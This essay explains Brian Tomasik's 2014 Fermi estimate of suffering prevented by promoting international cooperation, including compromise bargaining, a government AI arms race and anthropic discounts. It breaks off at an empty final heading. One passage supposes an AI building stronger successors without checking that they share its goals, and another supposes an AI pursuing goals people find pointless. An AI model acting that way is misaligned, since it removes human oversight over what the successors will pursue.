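# Brian Tomasik's "A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation"

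## Tomasik's 2013 argument for compromise between rival powers

*A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) is an essay that the American researcher Brian Tomasik wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. It estimates how much future suffering a person could prevent by working on international cooperation. The estimate is a Fermi calculation, a rough method that multiplies several guessed quantities, and it comes to 60,000 suffering-years per person-year. A suffering-year is one year of a human-sized mind's negative experience, and a person-year is one person working full time for one year. Much of the reasoning behind the number comes from essays Tomasik wrote in the second half of 2013 on why rivals with different values can gain from a deal and why governments might race each other to build AI.

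Tomasik graduated in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009, worked on Bing's search results at Microsoft until 2013, and helped start the institute that year. Volunteers did all its work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. For years it was a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its present name after moving to London, calling the old one "confusing and grandiose" for what it did. At the end of 2021, its operations moved to an independent British charity. The center's research now deals mainly with conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

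The institute's moral starting point is suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) illustrates the intuition with a visitor who could help a thousand beings living in misery on one planet or create a million happy beings on another, empty planet. Many people would go to the miserable planet first. Most views in the family still give some weight to other things, but negative utilitarianism, the strict form, counts only the reduction of suffering. Tomasik (2013) distinguishes three variants of negative utilitarianism, some looser than others, and says that he does not know which he holds but that they lead to roughly the same practical conclusions.

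### Deep ecologists against animal welfarists

People with such priorities are unlikely to control the whole future, so it matters what they could get by bargaining. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) opens with a hypothetical contest between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitat has to go. Both are racing to control the first strong AI, the 2014 essay's term for AI that has general intelligence and can shape the long-run future. The side that wins the race imposes its values on everything, which Tomasik calls "winner takes all".

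Each side's result is worth from 0 for total defeat to 100 for total victory. The two sides have equal resources and therefore equal chances of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each.

But the ecologists do not value all animals equally. They may care more about the diversity of species than the number of organisms, and more about big, majestic animals than termites and cockroaches. Some might accept lifelike robots, or simulated wildlife that omits the computations for suffering. The welfarists can therefore propose to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some copies of everything. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as complete victory, each side gets a certain 60 instead of an expected 50. This agreement is a compromise in Tomasik's sense because it gives each rival more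 of what it values, in expectation, than fighting for full control.

The 60 is a made-up figure. What the argument really needs is a fact about the shape of the possible deals. Let $x$ be the welfarists' score and $y$ the ecologists'. If the welfarists win a fight with probability $p$, the expected scores are $100p$ and $100(1-p)$, so every possible fight lies on the straight line $x + y = 100$. A deal can beat the fight for both sides only where the frontier, the curve of the best available deals, bows outward above that line. For illustration Tomasik uses

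$$y = 100 - \frac{x^2}{100}.$$

On this curve, the ecologists lose 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, and 19 points when the welfarists gain their last 10. The curve is bowed because of diminishing returns. Each side would satisfy its most important wishes first, so the last bit of control is worth little to the side that holds it and a lot to the other. An exactly even deal on the curve gives each side about 62 points, close to the 60 in the story.

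Tomasik's model includes no losses from fighting or from the race itself. The whole gain from compromise comes from blending two sets of values in a way that is better than a coin toss between them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Tomasik cites, argued instead that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war because war is costly.

The gain from compromise disappears when the factions' values cannot be combined. If one faction wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and neither minds risk, then a guaranteed two thirds of all resources is worth exactly as much to the paperclip faction as a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that compromise strictly gains nothing in this case. If the factions need different resources, however, both can gain from compromise even without any aversion to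 risk. For example, a paperclip faction wants planets with iron and carbon, while a faction that wants to run happy simulations needs stars for energy, so the two can trade.

Negative utilitarians should find this kind of trade easy, since they do not want to fill the cosmos with anything and need only some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering. Tomasik imagines them giving up stars and planets they might have controlled in return for other factions running slightly less efficient algorithms that do not suffer.

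### When one side is stronger

The example assumes equal odds for simplicity, but Tomasik also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. Without a deal, the expected scores are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, or (20, 80). Neither side will accept less than it expects from fighting, so the acceptable deals lie on the curve between (20, 96), where the ecologists take the entire gain, and about (44.7, 80), where the welfarists do.

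To choose a point on that stretch he turns to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Some of the values he computes are these:

| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.24 | 6 | 13.24 | 79.44 |
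| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 38 | 85.56 | 18 | 5.56 | 100.08 |
| 44.72 | 80 | 24.72 | 0 | 0 |

The product peaks near (34, 88). More exactly, the derivative of $(x-20)(20-x^2/100)$ is zero where $3x^2 - 40x - 2000 = 0$, at $x = 33.3$ and $y = 88.9$. The weaker side gains more from compromise. It gets about 14 points more than the 20 it would expect from fighting, while the stronger side gets about 8 more than its expected 80. If the odds are reversed, the ecologists become the weaker side and gain 8 points, while the welfarists gain 5.

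The exact split is open to doubt. Any deal on the stretch is stable once both sides have made the matching demands, because asking for more wrecks the agreement and asking for less only hurts the side that does it. Nash's rule selects one of these deals based on a set of axioms, but other axioms lead to different deals. Tomasik notes that for three or more factions, the literature offers at least three competing rules, which can give different results.

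The odds are also hard to determine. Tomasik thinks they should reflect a movement's potential to grow as well as its present resources, and he compares deciding whether to compromise to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Still, he would not want the movement against wild-animal suffering, which was then small, to settle early for too little.

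### Where bargaining fails

Tomasik asks why compromises aren't more common if they benefit everyone, but he does not claim to have solved the puzzle. He cites a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should divert offsetting parts of their budgets to a cause they both support. Nobody seems to have set this up, though it would do some good elsewhere without changing the balance of the gun debate. Perhaps each side overrates its own effectiveness, or the more effective side would want better than dollar-for-dollar terms. States face similar obstacles, since they may disagree about who would win a conflict and have reasons to deceive each other about their strength.

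Some agents would rationally refuse to compromise. For example, suppose an agent values a happy brain by the square of its size, and let $M$ be all the matter in the universe. Half the matter would give the agent a value proportional to $(M/2)^2 = M^2/4$, while a 50% chance of all of it is worth $M^2/2$, so the agent would prefer the gamble. The frontier between two such agents would curve inward, and the argument would favor conflict over compromise. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but offers little evidence.

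Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle to compromise. Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, and Tomasik gives disputes over holy lands and Iran's nuclear programme as examples. People are more open to trading one sacred value for another, so a deal may still be possible if it doesn't measure everything in a single unit such as money.

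The terms of a compromise also depend on each side's power. People think it fair for everyone to have an equal say, but a faction that would probably have lost the fight has little to bargain with, and Tomasik sees "no way around it". This is a serious limit for someone whose main concern is animals or artificial minds, because those beings have no bargaining power of their own and count only as far as some powerful party cares about them.

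The strongest objection to compromise in a race for strong AI is that it would be hard to enforce. A deal made before the race ends has to hold after one side has won, when the winner may have no opponent left to punish it for cheating. Tomasik describes the race as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Repeating such a game usually makes cooperation easier to sustain, and he points out that the parties can reward or punish each other at many smaller steps before the end, though this still leaves the problem of enforcing the deal at the last step.

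Distance makes the problem worse, because a faction in a far galaxy could destroy the inspectors sent to check on it and nobody could verify what had happened. Tomasik would prefer that the parties settle everything before the first probes leave, either by dividing up the universe or by agreeing on one mixed programme to spread everywhere. Either plan requires AI systems that keep their goals intact for billions of years, which he considers very hard to achieve.

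Tomasik (2013), in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, suggests a partial solution. If ecologists and welfarists came to sympathise with each other until everyone cared equally about both causes, they would adopt roughly the deal that equally powerful rivals would have struck, and nobody would have to enforce it because everyone would want it. Both sides should welcome this blending of values in advance, provided that the blend roughly matches the balance of power. He calls the method crude compared with a carefully designed bargain, but it works without institutions that can enforce contracts into the far future. It also makes education, dialogue and cultural exchange relevant to a problem that otherwise looks like pure game theory.

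### From ideologies to governments

The ecologists and welfarists stand in for rival nations, so the argument assumes that nations will be the ones racing to build AI. Tomasik defended that assumption in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in December 2013. He reasoned that powerful militaries would not leave private AI research alone forever, because AI is a matter of national security. He expected the American armed forces to eventually take over such a project from a company like Google or Facebook, unless they already had a more advanced one in secret. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries hard enough.

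Tomasik allowed that AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to see it coming, or that developers might stay hidden for long enough or move to a country that would shelter them. Still, he thought it reasonably likely that governments would either control the work or partner closely with a company such as Google.

Tomasik worried about a race between governments to build AI. In his view, whoever builds the first AI can take over the world, so each contestant has a strong motive to skimp on safety measures if that improves its odds of winning. He thought hostility also makes states more inclined to use AI as a weapon and narrows the set of people whose values the winner would consult. He discussed coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. He expected that in a cold war, Americans would balk at including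 the Chinese. This last worry is most closely connected to the model of compromise, because the gain in that model depends on the outcome still reflecting the loser's values.

In a later addition, Tomasik discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that competing teams would not share what they learn about controlling AI. He replied that they would not share what they learn about building it either, so secrecy would slow the race as well as make it less safe. He could not tell which effect was larger.

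The remedies he listed are mostly the ordinary business of diplomacy:

- stronger international institutions such as the UN, and in the long run some form of global government
- better nonproliferation treaties, and better ways to verify that states obey them
- research on what causes arms races and how to avert them
- moral tolerance and a weaker sense of nationalism
- trade, democracy and whatever else has made war less likely in the past

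Tolerance would work in the same way as moral blending. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared which country won, they would have no reason to race. Tomasik guessed that promoting cooperation ranked below technical research on AI safety as a cause for donors, though cooperation had the advantage of being mainstream.

He also asked whether he should be writing about an AI arms race, since a friend had warned him that discussing one might lead governments to start it sooner. He decided the risk was small, partly because powerful AI was already common in popular films, and partly because governments that think about the problem decades ahead have time to negotiate before any of them falls far behind.

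Tomasik cites a discouraging historical record. Ted Greenwood, writing in 1986, found no arms-control agreement that had stopped the United States from pursuing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. On the Soviet side he found one possible case, the limit on multiple warheads in the SALT II treaty. A year later Greenwood judged the treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it too restricted only one use of a known technology and did not restrict development. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a global agreement on AI weapons would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and that international institutions cannot verify one.

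The bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, discussed in Tomasik's arms-race essay, are evidence on the other side. Greenwood's evidence concerns attempts to hold a technology back, so it bears less on Tomasik's hope that two powers could agree on whose values strong AI should serve. They could in principle do so while building it at full speed. McGinnis's point about verification is harder to answer, because each power would have to know what the other was putting into its system. Tomasik's best hope was political unification, because a single world government with a monopoly on military development, like the one the US government has within its borders, would have nobody to race. He did not want to rely on it, and thought that arms control also had to work in a world of separate states.

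## The calculation of January 2014

A month after the arms-race essay, Tomasik estimated the value of promoting cooperation in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He estimated what fraction of all future suffering a person-year of work on cooperation would prevent, then multiplied it by his estimate of total future suffering. He deliberately set the inputs lower than he thought likely. Each probability in the scenario is conditional on the earlier ones, so the 20% for strong AI is the chance given that nothing else has wiped out humanity first.

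### The fraction of suffering prevented

| Input | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI for a few centuries | 40% | 0.4 |
| Humanity develops strong AI in that time | 20% | 0.08 |
| The AI carries human values | 5% | 0.004 |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% | 0.0002 |
| Nations race to build the AI, each for its own values | 10% | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
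| Enough work on cooperation turns the race into compromise | 10% | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| One person-year as a share of "enough" | 1 in 10 billion | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Cut in suffering that compromise brings | 1 in 1,000 | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| The difference between the nations' values would have lasted | 10% | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Backfire discount | 0.3 | $6 \times 10^{-21}$ |

Tomasik's only justification for the first two values is that he means them to be low. They are pessimistic, since a 40% chance of avoiding extinction from other causes leaves a 60% chance that something other than AI kills everyone. But pessimistic values make the estimate smaller here, as he intended.

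His reasons for the two 5% inputs, which together cut the estimate by a factor of 400, are easier to find. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that human values will shape the future only if a single agent or governing body controls it, keeps its goals stable while it modifies itself, and has designers who care about those values. Otherwise, competition may favour highly optimised minds that have no use for leisure or relationships, or an AI may pursue a goal that people find pointless. Even an AI with no rival on Earth might fear extraterrestrial competitors and rush to build stronger successors without checking that they share its goals.

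Tomasik gives a race a 10% chance, which is low given that he had called government control of AI reasonably likely in the Center on Long-Term Risk's arms-race essay. But the event here is narrower, because each nation must want the AI to serve its own interests and values. With the 10% figure, the whole scenario has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening.

Tomasik imagines "enough" work as 1% of working adults devoting their careers to moral tolerance and international cooperation for 200 years. With about 5 billion working people at any time, that makes 50 million people and 10 billion person-years. For comparison, he notes that American universities award about 4,500 social science doctorates a year and that the US government, including the military, employs just over 4 million people. He gives even this effort only a 10% chance of success, which might take the form of a democratic world government.

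### Where the 1 in 1,000 comes from

Suppose that two superpowers are racing and one cares slightly more about suffering than the other. Tomasik's example of such a difference is that the United States cares more about animal welfare than China. Let $X$ be the amount of future suffering if the more caring power wins, and $1.02X$ the amount if its rival wins. With equal odds, winner takes all leads to an expected

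$$\frac{X + 1.02X}{2} = 1.01X.$$

Tomasik supposes that a compromise would bring this down to $1.009X$ because of diminishing returns, as in his story of the ecologists and welfarists. The reduction is $0.001X$ out of $1.01X$, or about 1 in 1,000.

This deal goes only a tenth of the way from the average outcome to the better one. On the 0-to-100 scale from Tomasik's story of the ecologists and welfarists, it raises the more caring power's score from 50 to 55, whereas each side in that story got 60. On these numbers, someone who cares only about suffering would gain exactly as much by raising the more caring power's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, since $0.55X + 0.45 \times 1.02X = 1.009X$. The deal's practical advantage is that the other side has less reason to resist it.

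More generally, if the two outcomes differ by a fraction $d$ and compromise goes a fraction $s$ of the way from the average to the better one, the cut in suffering is

$$\frac{s\,d/2}{1 + d/2}.$$

Tomasik sets $d = 0.02$ and $s = 0.1$. If the two futures differed by 20% instead of 2%, the cut would be about nine times larger. $s$ depends on the shape of the possible deals. With constant returns, as between the paperclip and staple factions, both $s$ and the estimate are zero.

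The next input is the probability that the difference in values would have been permanent, which Tomasik puts at only 10%. If each AI extrapolated its makers' values, an American AI and a Chinese AI might arrive at the same values, leaving nothing to compromise about.

The backfire discount accounts for the chance that the work does harm. For example, activists might win changes to nuclear policy that upset mutual deterrence and make conflicts worse. Tomasik supposes a 65% chance that efforts to promote cooperation do promote it and a 35% chance that they hinder it by an equal amount, which leaves 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. *Five Ways to Handle Flow-Through Effects*, an essay on counting the indirect effects of charity, makes the same adjustment. There, a 60% chance that economic development does 100 units of good and a 40% chance that it does 100 units of harm give an expected 20 units of good.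 The essay warns that such adjustments are "very simplistic".

### The amount of suffering at stake

Tomasik takes the size of the future from Nick Bostrom, who estimated how many human minds the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, could support as computer simulations. Bostrom multiplied the number of stars by the computing power available from each, in operations per second, and divided by what a human brain needs:

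$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}.$$

Bostrom estimated that $10^{38}$ lives are lost for every century that colonisation is delayed. If a life lasts about a century, this is equivalent to $10^{38}$ people alive at once, which is how Tomasik uses the figure. He assumes this population survives for $10^{10}$ years, which gives $10^{48}$ years of experience, and then applies three discounts.

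He supposes that only $10^{-5}$ of this experience, weighted by intensity, is negative. It might occur in simulated wild animals or in "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger AI system that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to count as suffering. The probability that colonisation on this scale ever happens is $10^{-8}$. Tomasik adds that one could just as well assume a probability of $10^{-6}$ and suppose that 1% of the computing involves pleasure or pain. Finally, there is the anthropic discount of $10^{-10}$, for the improbability that we are among the few who can influence so vast a future. The suffering in our hands is then

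$$10^{48} \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-8} \times 10^{-10} = 10^{25} \text{ suffering-years}.$$

Multiplying this by $6 \times 10^{-21}$ gives the essay's result, 60,000 suffering-years prevented per person-year of work. If a person-year is 50 weeks of 40 hours, an hour of work prevents 30 suffering-years, and a minute prevents half a suffering-year.

To get a figure per dollar, Tomasik assumes a salary of $150,000 a year. He admits this is very high for a nonprofit, but he wants to use the cost of hiring someone talented who would otherwise do nothing altruistic. A person willing to work for much less is probably committed to the cause already and could have earned money to donate instead. At this salary, each dollar prevents 0.4 suffering-years, or about 150 suffering-days.

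These large results depend on simulated minds. Bostrom also gave a more conservative estimate for biological humans, $10^{10}$ per star or $10^{23}$ in all. With that estimate and Tomasik's other inputs unchanged, a year of work would prevent only about two days of suffering, even if colonisation were certain.

The calculation may also double count in a way that makes its result too low. If $10^{-8}$ is the overall probability of colonisation on this scale, and such colonisation requires humanity to survive and build strong AI, then Tomasik has discounted for survival and strong AI twice. Removing the 40% and the 20% from one side of the calculation would raise the result to 750,000.

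### How the result moves

Tomasik points out that the result depends heavily on the anthropic discount. With $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-10}$, the result is 6 billion suffering-years per year of work, or 40,000 per dollar. Lowering the discount by the same factor, to $10^{-15}$, gives 0.6 suffering-years per year of work. The essay gives no reason to prefer $10^{-10}$ to either of these values.

The backfire discount moves the result much less, but it can turn it negative. If $p$ is the probability that the work helps cooperation, the result is $200{,}000 \times (2p - 1)$:

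| Chance that the work helps | Chance that it harms | Suffering-years prevented per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 60,000 |
| 55% | 45% | 20,000 |
| 51% | 49% | 4,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 55% | −20,000 |

Each percentage point is worth 4,000 suffering-years. The result also depends on Tomasik's assumption that a failure does as much harm as a success does good. If failures did about 1.9 times as much harm as successes did good, the result would be zero even at 65%. He offers the nuclear example to show that harm is possible, but gives no evidence that it happens 35% of the time rather than 50%.

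### Whether every year of work counts equally

Tomasik assumes that a smaller effort has a proportionally smaller effect, so 5 billion person-years would bring a 5% chance of compromise instead of 10%. One person-year then adds $10^{-11}$ to the chance. This is the average contribution to a campaign of 50 million people, and one extra person's contribution could be very different.

It could easily be smaller. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise the effective altruism movement for assuming that a little more work always brings a little more benefit. Many social changes instead have a tipping point. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. In their model of such customs, the first people to stop are worse off, and nearly all the benefit comes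 with the person who tips the balance. They apply this to political institutions too. International cooperation seems to fit the same pattern, since a world government either exists or doesn't, and a state that accepts limits before its rivals do may only weaken itself.

But nobody knows where the tipping point is, and that ignorance smooths out the expected returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked this out in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014. He considered problems that people solve completely once they have put in some amount of work $D$, and not at all before. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of $D$, he suggests treating every doubling between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$ as equally likely to contain it. When the total work is $z$, one more unit has a chance of

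$$\frac{1}{z \ln(y/x)}$$

of making the difference. Cotton-Barratt thinks that political lobbying for systemic change may belong in this category.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that compromise is achievable with between 1 million and 10 billion person-years of work. If people will do 10 million person-years in total, an extra one is worth about 109 times Tomasik's figure, or 6.5 million suffering-years. If they will do close to 10 billion, it is worth about a ninth of his figure, or 6,500 suffering-years. The two models agree at about 1.1 billion person-years, which is what 5.4 million people would do in 200 years. With fewer people than that, Tomasik's straight line gives too low a value, unless they do less than the smallest amount of work that could succeed, in which case an extra year achieves nothing.

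The total that matters is the work everyone will have done by the time of the race, which may be much more than they have done so far. Tomasik makes a similar point about research on controlling AI, which received perhaps a million dollars a year in 2014. Its returns looked huge because so few people worked on it, but if large funders were going to arrive later anyway, early work would mostly add a little to a large total. He did think early work could be valuable for bringing those funders in. For cooperation, the total is already sizeable, since, as he wrote in the arms-race essay, world peace is hardly a goal unique to effective altruists.

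Cotton-Barratt also found roughly logarithmic returns for fields of many separate problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policies. Each doubling of total resources adds about the same benefit, so with five times the resources, the next unit brings about a fifth of the return. This model fits the slow accumulation of treaties and institutions better than a single tipping point does, and it again makes the value of a year's work depend on how many others are doing it.

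### Is it a lower bound?

Low guesses give a lower bound for the scenario Tomasik traced if all of them, including the 65%, really are low. They give a lower bound for the total effect of the work only if the effects he left out add up to zero or more. This is a big condition, because he says that most of the expected impact of promoting compromise probably comes from scenarios he ignores.

Tomasik had already explained in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) why one can't assume that ignored effects cancel out. He imagines an argument about seat belts with his younger self. Seat belts prevent injuries and deaths, which is good, but the people they save will each eat over a thousand chickens. Safer cars also mean more driving and more parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals to live short lives and die painfully. More driving also warms the climate, which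 may destabilise politics and make compromise harder in the far future. The verdict changes at every step, so it largely depends on where one stops counting and assumes that the remaining effects cancel out.

The calculation is very vulnerable to this problem because the estimated benefit is only $6 \times 10^{-21}$ of the suffering at stake. If the same year of work also increased expected future suffering by that fraction, for instance by making space colonisation slightly more likely, the net benefit would be zero.

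Tomasik's best answer is that the considerations we know about may be evidence about those we don't. He illustrates this with a boy, Andrew, who keeps changing his mind about donating blood as he discovers new considerations. Their values are 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1, where positive numbers favour donating. The average is 1, but the standard error is 2.6, so they hardly help him predict whether the next consideration will favour donating. Starting fights with strangers is a clearer case, since almost every known consideration counts against it and new ones probably will too.

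By this reasoning, 60,000 is a lower bound for someone who already has good reason, independent of the calculation, to think cooperation is beneficial overall. Tomasik also quotes an objection from the writer Magnus Vinding, who thinks undiscovered considerations probably depend on one another in complicated ways, and our entire system of values could change along with them. Past considerations would then be a poor guide to future ones.

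### How Tomasik wanted the figure used

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik asks readers not to quote his result beside standard cost-effectiveness figures, such as years of healthy life saved per dollar. He calls his inputs "noisy and arbitrary", but his more important reason is that a single long chain of guesses is a bad way to compare projects that affect the far future in many ways.

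A health charity's usual figure, for example, leaves out the charity's effects on the far future. Comparing this figure with 150 suffering-days per dollar would mean counting $10^{25}$ suffering-years for one project and none for the other. In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*, published two days after the calculation, Tomasik shows how such gaps shrink as more effects are counted. He imagines a charity that scores 1,000 on its main measure, against 1 for another. On three other measures, the first scores 10, 40 and −20, and the second 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. He suspected that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times.

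Tomasik thought the exercise was still worth doing, because explicit estimates make it easier to find holes in an argument. He did not claim that promoting cooperation was better than other causes, and doubted that it would rank first if someone made similar calculations for them.

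## Tomasik's doubts about the number and his other reasons, 2014 to 2018

The anthropic discount moves the estimate more than any other input. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik calls anthropic considerations an "Achilles heel" for calculations about the far future. If $A$ is the discount and everything else stays as he set it, a year of work prevents

$$6 \times 10^{-21} \times 10^{35} \times A = 6 \times 10^{14} \times A$$

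suffering-years. Below about $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$ the result is less than one suffering-year, so a person would do better to spare a single being a year of pain today.

### The leverage penalty

We would be in an odd position if we could influence so vast a future, because almost everyone else who ever lives would come too late to affect how it begins. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that, in general, the chance of any one person being able to affect $N$ people should fall as $N$ grows. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. Hanson was discussing Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens to hurt an enormous number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Tomasik (2016) explains in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future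 Fanaticism* that if the chance of being able to affect $N$ people is $k/N$ for some constant $k$, the expected number of people helped is $N \times k/N = k$, whatever number the mugger names.

A strict penalty of this kind would reduce the 2014 result to almost nothing. Ten billion people living for a century have a total of $10^{12}$ years of experience, while the future they supposedly control contains $10^{48}$. Discounting by that ratio, $10^{-36}$, would leave $6 \times 10^{-22}$ suffering-years per year of work, which is well under a trillionth of a second.

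Tomasik's discount of $10^{-10}$ is much milder because he allows for the chance that the anthropic argument is mistaken. On that basis the figure is cautious, since someone with even a 1% doubt about the argument would set the discount at 0.01 and get 6 trillion suffering-years. But Tomasik calls this allowance for doubt a "fudge" and finds it suspicious, because the same appeal could let all sorts of weird considerations dominate. He is more comfortable with it here because many intelligent people think the far future is important.

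The same problem is worse if physics allows infinite computation, because the expected suffering at stake and the amount that each second of work prevents are then both infinite. Tomasik replies that this does not help anyone choose between projects, because everything we do has some effect on the far future and would be multiplied in the same way. He also thinks the chance that we are among the few who influence infinitely many minds should shrink towards one over infinity, which leaves the calculation with no clear answer.

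### What simulations do to the far future

Yudkowsky objected that the leverage penalty can make a person disbelieve in a huge opportunity no matter how strong the evidence is. Suppose a being who claims to run our universe opens a fiery portal in the sky and offers to save an astronomical number of lives for $5. Under the penalty, we would still have to doubt him. Tomasik answers that a universe with that much computing power probably contains a vast number of fake offers for each real one, so the doubt is roughly right.

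He applies the same thought to our influence over the future, using Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Advanced civilisations might run many simulations of planets like Earth and their inhabitants. Most people with experiences like ours would then live in simulations, and most of those simulations would probably be short, because long ones use far more computing power. Work aimed at the far future achieves nothing in a short simulation, but someone who helps animals today has many simulated copies who make the same decision and help animals too.

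The paper compares the impact of far-future work, $L$, with that of short-term work, $S$. It uses these quantities:

- $N$ is the experience that a civilisation about to colonise space goes on to create, on average, measured in years of human-level experience.
- $E$ is the experience on Earth over the next century or two, in the same unit.
- $T$ is how much more it matters to influence a year of far-future experience than a year of present experience, because it may be more intense and easier to control.
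- $D$ is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future in the intended direction.
- $F$ is the share of far-future experience that occurs in detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space.

On a real Earth, far-future work is worth $N \times T \times D$ and short-term work is worth $E$. For every $E$ years of experience on a real planet, there are $F \times N$ on simulated ones, so the chance that our Earth is real is $E/(E + FN)$. Far-future work counts only if it is real, while short-term work counts either way. The ratio is therefore

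$$\frac{L}{S} = \frac{E}{E + FN} \times \frac{N T D}{E} = \frac{T \times D}{E/N + F}.$$

A larger future shrinks $E/N$ but doesn't change $F$, so the ratio can never exceed $T \times D / F$, and it grows without limit only if $F$ is zero. Once simulated Earths greatly outnumber real ones, doubling the size of the future doubles what people on a real Earth can influence but also halves the chance that ours is real. Tomasik thinks a 1% or even 0.01% probability of such simulations is enough for the argument.

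He sets $T$ at $10^4$, supposing that 0.01% of future experience might be $10^8$ times as intense as ours. $D$ is $10^{-3}$. For $F$ he guesses that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes into simulating ancestors, and that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before colonisation, which makes $10^{-6}$. Since $E/N$ may be below $10^{-30}$, it drops out, and

$$\frac{L}{S} \approx \frac{10^4 \times 10^{-3}}{10^{-6}} = 10^7.$$

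Work on the far future still matters ten million times as much as short-term work, though people who ignore simulations might have claimed a factor of something like $10^{30}$. Tomasik stresses that other inputs could make the ratio less than 1. He thinks $F$ could be anywhere from nearly 100% to below $10^{-15}$, but changing $F$ alone would not be enough, because with his values of $T$ and $D$ the far future matters ten times as much even if $F$ is 1. If future experience is no more intense or controllable than ours, so that $T$ is 1, short-term work matters more once $F$ exceeds one in a thousand.

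These values also matter for the 2014 estimate. If $E/N$ is $10^{-30}$ and $F$ is $10^{-6}$, the chance that our Earth is real is about $10^{-24}$. Using this as the anthropic discount would cut the result to a fiftieth of a second of suffering per year of work. Tomasik prefers to think of a person as all her copies at once. On that view, the copies on real Earths do affect the far future, so their work needs no discount, while short-term work is multiplied by the number of simulated copies. The ratio between far-future and short-term work is $10^7$ on both views, but the absolute number of suffering-years changes by a factor of $10^{24}$, so it depends almost entirely on a disputed choice about how to count oneself.

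Part of $D$ covers the chance that later generations, or an AI, will discard our values, which the 2014 inputs already allow for. The rest covers doubt about whether an action helps or harms, which applies directly to cooperation. On many far-future questions, Tomasik is about 53% confident that he is doing good rather than harm. Replacing the backfire discount of 0.3 with 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 lowers the result to 12,000 suffering-years per person-year, or 29 suffering-days per dollar. He may have been more confident about cooperation than about far-future questions in general, but he had offered 65% as a deliberately low guess.

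### Working on the far future first

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik also gives an argument for far-future work that accepts a severe anthropic discount. Suppose humanity lasts either a few more centuries or billions of years, and the longer future contains $N$ times as much experience. (This $N$ is a ratio, unlike the one in the 2016 paper.) If the anthropic penalty reduces the probability of the long future to $1/N$, far-future work is worth $N \times 1/N = 1$, the same as short-term work.

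Tomasik breaks the tie with the value of information. Altruists start with far-future work, including research on whether it is worthwhile, and halfway through the short scenario they learn the answer for certain. If the future is short, they switch and still get half the value of short-term work. If it is long, they carry on and get $N$. Their expected value is

$$\frac{N-1}{N} \times 0.5 + \frac{1}{N} \times N \approx 1.5,$$

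which is 50% better than doing only short-term work.

He admits that the argument has a weakness, since people could also start with short-term work and reconsider halfway. This plan does just as well if they learn the same thing and if half the time on far-future work yields half its value. They get 0.5 from the first half, about 0.5 from continuing if the future is short, and $N/2 \times 1/N = 0.5$ from switching if it is long, again about 1.5 in all. The argument therefore depends on Tomasik's further claim that people who start with far-future work will be wiser at the halfway point. He calls it suggestive rather than airtight, and notes that altruists who postpone practical help might lose the motivation to give any.

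### The seven other reasons

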